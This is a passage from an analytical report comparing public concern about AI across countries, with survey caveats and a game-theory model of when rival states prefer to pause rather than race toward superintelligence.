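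People outside the United States also fear that AI will escape human control. Zhang and Johnson report that many respondents in the Public First poll described scenarios in which AI "takes control", and just over a third of the whole sample ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years. In Britain, as in the United States, a minority of people name AI when they have to think of threats themselves. When researchers asked British adults for the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next century, without offering a list, about 9% named AI, compared with 58% who named climate change and 42% who named nuclear weapons.

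### Income, growth and exposure

Most explanations of these differences rest on comparing two or three countries, or on a simple correlation. A regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant, would be better evidence. With only 25 countries, though, it would still be difficult to separate the effect of wealth from other factors, because rich countries also tend to have older populations, more internet use and different newspapers.

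Income, the explanation people mention most, is only weakly correlated with concern about AI. Comparing Poushter and colleagues' figures for concern with the World Bank's figures for income per head gives a correlation of about 0.3, which could be chance in a sample this small. Germans and Swedes are much richer than Greeks and Brazilians and much less concerned. Income is more strongly correlated with awareness, and Poushter and colleagues find a correlation of 0.81 between a country's income per head and the share of its people who have heard a lot about AI.

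Income predicts hope better than it predicts worry. Both Public First and the Melbourne team found more optimism or trust in poorer countries. But this pattern is either recent or depends on the question asked. In the 2021 World Risk Poll, people in low-income regions were the most likely to expect harm. In Kenya, 57% expected harm then, but a middling 31% were more concerned than excited in 2025. Kenya was poor in both years, so poverty alone can't explain both results.

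Economic growth may matter more than wealth, though this is still a conjecture. Zhang and Johnson link optimism in developing countries to the expectation that AI will bring growth and opportunities. That fits Vietnam and India, which have grown fast, and Italy and Greece, where incomes have stagnated for much of this century. It doesn't fit Japan well, because Japan has also grown slowly but its people are less worried about AI than average.

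Exposure to technology is a better-supported explanation, at least for differences between people in the same country. In the World Risk Poll, 44% of people with internet access expected AI to mostly help, compared with 28% of those without. The difference remained among people with similar education, so education alone doesn't explain it, though this comparison isn't a full regression. Among South Koreans who had heard a lot about AI, 39% were more excited than concerned, about twice the share among those who had heard a little.

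This pattern doesn't hold between countries. Across Pew's 25 countries, the correlation between having heard a lot about AI and being more concerned than excited is about +0.36, so better-informed publics are, if anything, slightly more worried. Learning about AI may still calm people, while something else about rich countries makes them more worried. Or calm people may be more likely to read about AI. In either case, more exposure to AI wouldn't necessarily make a country less concerned.

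There is little direct evidence about exposure at work. The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*, which covers the Melbourne study, reports that 66% of people use AI regularly and 56% have made mistakes in their work because of it. Regular use can therefore give people reasons to worry about AI as well as reasons to trust it.

### Trust, stories and the race

Trust in government is the best-supported explanation for the differences between countries. In Pew's survey, 89% of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, and few Indians were concerned about AI. In Greece, only 22% trusted their country to regulate it, and 47% were more concerned than excited. In the United States, 44% trusted their country and 50% were more concerned than excited. Stanford HAI found that people in Southeast Asia were both the most optimistic about AI and the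 most trusting of their governments to regulate it.

Individuals show the same pattern as countries. Poushter and colleagues found that people who are more enthusiastic about AI generally trust their country more to regulate it. The closest thing to regression evidence is a statistical model in the Melbourne team's 2023 study of 17 countries. Of the influences compared, confidence in institutions and safeguards was most strongly related to trust in AI. But people can trust AI without thinking it harmless, and the relationship could run the other way if people who like AI assume that officials can manage it. Party loyalty also complicates the relationship. In the United States, under a Republican president, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted their country to regulate AI.

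Researchers have barely tested whether alarming news makes some nations more fearful. To do so, they would have to compare coverage in each country's own languages with polls. The 27-country study of AI news described earlier included only articles in English, so it can't show what Japanese or Brazilian readers saw.

There is some evidence against the popular idea that national attitudes to AI come from fiction, with Americans influenced by the Terminator and the Japanese by Astro Boy, a friendly robot in comics and cartoons. In 2007, Christoph Bartneck and colleagues tested attitudes to robots among 467 people from seven countries. The Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests, and the Americans were the most positive. About half the participants came from online communities for owners of a robot dog, so they didn't represent their countries. Still, Americans had already seen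 the *Terminator* films by 2007, so if fiction were the main cause of their worry, it should have had some effect by then.

A country's position in the AI race is also a poor predictor of how worried its public is. The United States has the leading companies and one of the most worried publics, while China has strong companies and seems to have one of the calmest. People's beliefs about who is leading are no better a predictor. *People around the world see a winner on AI*, a Politico account of the Public First poll, reports that people in 11 of the 15 countries saw China as the leader. Most people in the United States, Japan, India and Vietnam saw the United States as dominant, and those four countries include the gloomiest in the poll and two of the most hopeful.

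Americans' view of which country is ahead in AI depends on how pollsters ask. In the Public First poll, just over half called their country the dominant AI superpower. But Pew Research Center found that three times as many Americans said China was more advanced in developing AI as said the United States was, and many were unsure.

### How far the answers can be compared

Some differences between countries may come from how the surveys are worded. "Concerned" in English can mean anything from interested to frightened, so translators have to choose a stronger or milder word. "Artificial intelligence" also needs explaining in places where many people have never heard of it. The World Risk Poll's explanation mentioned robots that make their own decisions, which may have alarmed a Tanzanian farmer more than a description of a translation app.

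Many people in poorer countries did not answer Pew's question. In India, only 74% chose one of the three options, compared with 99% in South Korea. The share of Indians more concerned than excited is 19% of everyone surveyed, but 26% of those who answered. By the second figure, India would still be well below average, but no longer close to South Korea.

People in different cultures also use answer scales differently. In 1995 Chuansheng Chen and colleagues compared students in Japan, Taiwan, Canada and the United States. The East Asian students chose the middle of a scale more often and the Americans chose the ends more often, though this seldom changed the comparison between countries. In Pew's survey, 61% of South Koreans and 55% of Japanese chose "equally concerned and excited", compared with 38% of Americans. Leaving out that middle answer, 83% of Americans, 64% of Japanese and 42% of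 South Koreans were more concerned than excited. The countries stay in the same order, so a preference for the middle answer can't explain the whole gap. Differences in scale use could matter more for GlobeScan's figures, since "very serious" is probably an extreme answer.

Online samples are less representative in poor countries than in rich ones. In countries such as India, Indonesia and South Africa, the people who answer Ipsos polls online are more urban, more educated and better off than the general population. Within countries, internet users and educated people tend to be more hopeful about AI, so online polls probably make these publics look more optimistic than they are. This may partly explain why Africans seemed much gloomier in the World Risk Poll, which included people without internet access, than Nigerians did in 2026.

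In China, respondents may also be careful about what they tell a stranger. Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg measured this for political questions in 2019 with a list experiment. In this method, half the participants say how many statements on a list they agree with, and the other half do the same with one sensitive statement added. The difference between the two averages estimates the share who agree with the sensitive statement, without any individual having to admit it. On four measures of support for the regime, direct questions gave figures about 25 percentage points higher than the list experiment did.

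Some Chinese respondents may hide their worries about AI because the government promotes the technology heavily, although criticising it is less dangerous than criticising the Communist Party. Such caution can't be the only reason for the low Chinese figure, since about the same share of young people in Italy and Japan called the dangers very serious. The most careful comparison, Pew's survey of 25 countries, leaves out China, the country that matters most for an agreement with the United States.

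### When a pause suits both sides

A common argument against an international pause is that any country that stops will lose to one that doesn't. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to work out when this argument is wrong. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe.

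The model has two states, and each chooses to race or to pause. A state that pauses takes every precaution and can still build superintelligence later, so this is a delay and not a permanent ban. A state that races moves faster, but if it wins there is a 15% chance that it loses control of the system. There are then three possible results for each state:

- It wins safely, which is worth 1.
- Its rival wins safely, which is worth 1 − W. W is the winner's advantage, from 0 (winning brings no advantage) to 1 (the winner takes everything).
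- The winner loses control, which costs both states C. If C is 3, losing control is three times as bad as a safe win is good.

Let s be the chance that a state would keep control if it won, and s′ the same for its rival. Each is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races. A state's expected payoff is

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [s′(1 − W) − (1 − s′)C]

A state's chance of winning depends on which state is ahead, what each state chooses and the technology's uncertainty, which Roussel and colleagues call σ. With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, two equally capable rivals each have a 50% chance of winning if they make the same choice. If one races while the other pauses, the racer's chance rises to 82%. The next table gives one state's payoff for three values of C.

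| One state's choice | Rival's choice | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Race | Pause | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| Pause | Race | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |
| Race | Race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |

When C is 1, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 0.28 each, although a joint pause would have given them 0.50 each. Roussel and colleagues call this Preemption.

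When C is 3, a state does best by copying its rival. If the rival pauses, pausing gives 0.50 and racing 0.33. If the rival races, racing gives −0.03 and pausing −0.19. Once both states are pausing, or both are racing, neither gains by switching alone. The outcome depends on whether each believes the other will pause, so the paper calls this situation Trust. When C is 10, pausing is better even if the rival races, so neither state needs to trust the other.

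The thresholds between these cases follow from setting the payoffs equal. For equal rivals, joining a pause is in a state's own interest if

C ≥ W(1 − e^−B) / [2(1 − s)] − 1

and pausing alone is in its interest if

C ≥ sW(e^B − 1) / [2(1 − s)] − 1

Here s is 0.85, and B, which measures the speed gained by racing, equals (1 − s)/σ, or 1.5 in the example. The thresholds are then about 1.6 for joining a pause and 8.9 for pausing alone. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, the thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9. Greater uncertainty about the technology also lowers them, because racing then gives a state a smaller advantage.

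A country that is behind in AI has to be more worried about catastrophe than its rival before it will agree to pause. Suppose the country ahead would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. It would join a pause whatever the cost of catastrophe (C), and would pause alone once C passed 1.4. The country behind wouldn't join until C reached 3.6, because racing is its best chance of catching up. Between those two values, the country ahead pauses and the other races, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. If leaders in both countries believed their own country was behind, each would need the higher level of concern before agreeing to pause.

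### The risk each side perceives

C stands for how bad a catastrophe would be, but people disagree at least as much about how likely it is. In their model, Roussel and colleagues set that likelihood at 15% for a state that races, based on surveys of AI researchers. Those researchers were judging the risk from AI in general, not how much of it a pause would remove.

The thresholds change sharply if leaders expect the same gain in speed from racing but estimate the danger differently. With the other numbers from the example, they become:

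| Perceived chance that a racing winner loses control | C needed to join a pause | C needed to pause alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 38 | 171 |
| 5% | 6.8 | 32 |
| 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 30% | 0.3 | 3.1 |

This variation isn't in the paper, where a state that takes less risk also gains less speed. It shows why an agreement depends so much on how likely leaders think a catastrophe is. A leader who puts the risk at 30% would join a pause even if a catastrophe were only a third as bad as victory is good. A leader who puts it at 1% would join only if they thought a catastrophe was 38 times as bad as victory is good. Someone who takes catastrophe to mean literal extinction might well think so, but someone who pictures a costly accident would not.

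A joint pause depends on the less worried side. Suppose C is 3 for one equal rival and 1 for the other. The second will race regardless, so the first will race too, despite its greater worry. If C for the first state is 10, it will pause alone, but the rival then has an 82% chance of winning, and the overall risk of catastrophe falls only from 15% to about 12%. On these assumptions, a campaign that alarms Americans but has no effect in China would reduce the risk only slightly, while a smaller rise in concern on both sides could remove the risk that comes from racing.

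Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. They cite the open letters of 2023, polls of Americans, and the network of AI safety institutes that ten countries and the European Union agreed to form in 2024. None of this evidence measures opinion in China, and some of the governments they cite have since shifted their focus towards AI's opportunities. Their model also assumes that both states perceive the same cost of losing control, C. They leave differing beliefs, races among more than two states, and domestic politics to later work.

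Leaders decide whether their countries race to develop AI, and their views can differ widely from the public's. The US government relied on a voluntary accord in September 2026, although most Americans wanted slower development. In China, the government may be more concerned than the public. It signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI in 2023, even though young Chinese people seem to be among the least worried in the world. An authoritarian government can join an agreement without public pressure, and can leave it without answering to voters who demanded it. Polls are therefore better evidence of how much freedom a democratic leader has than of what any leader thinks.

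Public opinion could still make an agreement harder to keep. If an agreement depends on trust, each country has to believe that the other will hold back. In the median country Pew surveyed, 48% of people had little or no trust in the United States to regulate AI effectively, and 60% had little or no trust in China to do so. Pew also found that 43% of Americans thought it extremely or very important that their country lead the world in AI. Voters who distrust the other country and want their own to lead would have reason to suspect that a pause was a trick.

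People might also misjudge how worried others are. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Global concern about climate change reaches record high* reports that people in the 2025 World Risk Poll underestimated how serious a threat others in their country considered climate change. If Americans and Chinese people also underestimate each other's concern about AI, both countries could keep racing when each would have accepted a pause. A pollster could test this by asking people in both countries how worried they are about losing control of AI and how worried they think people in the other country are.
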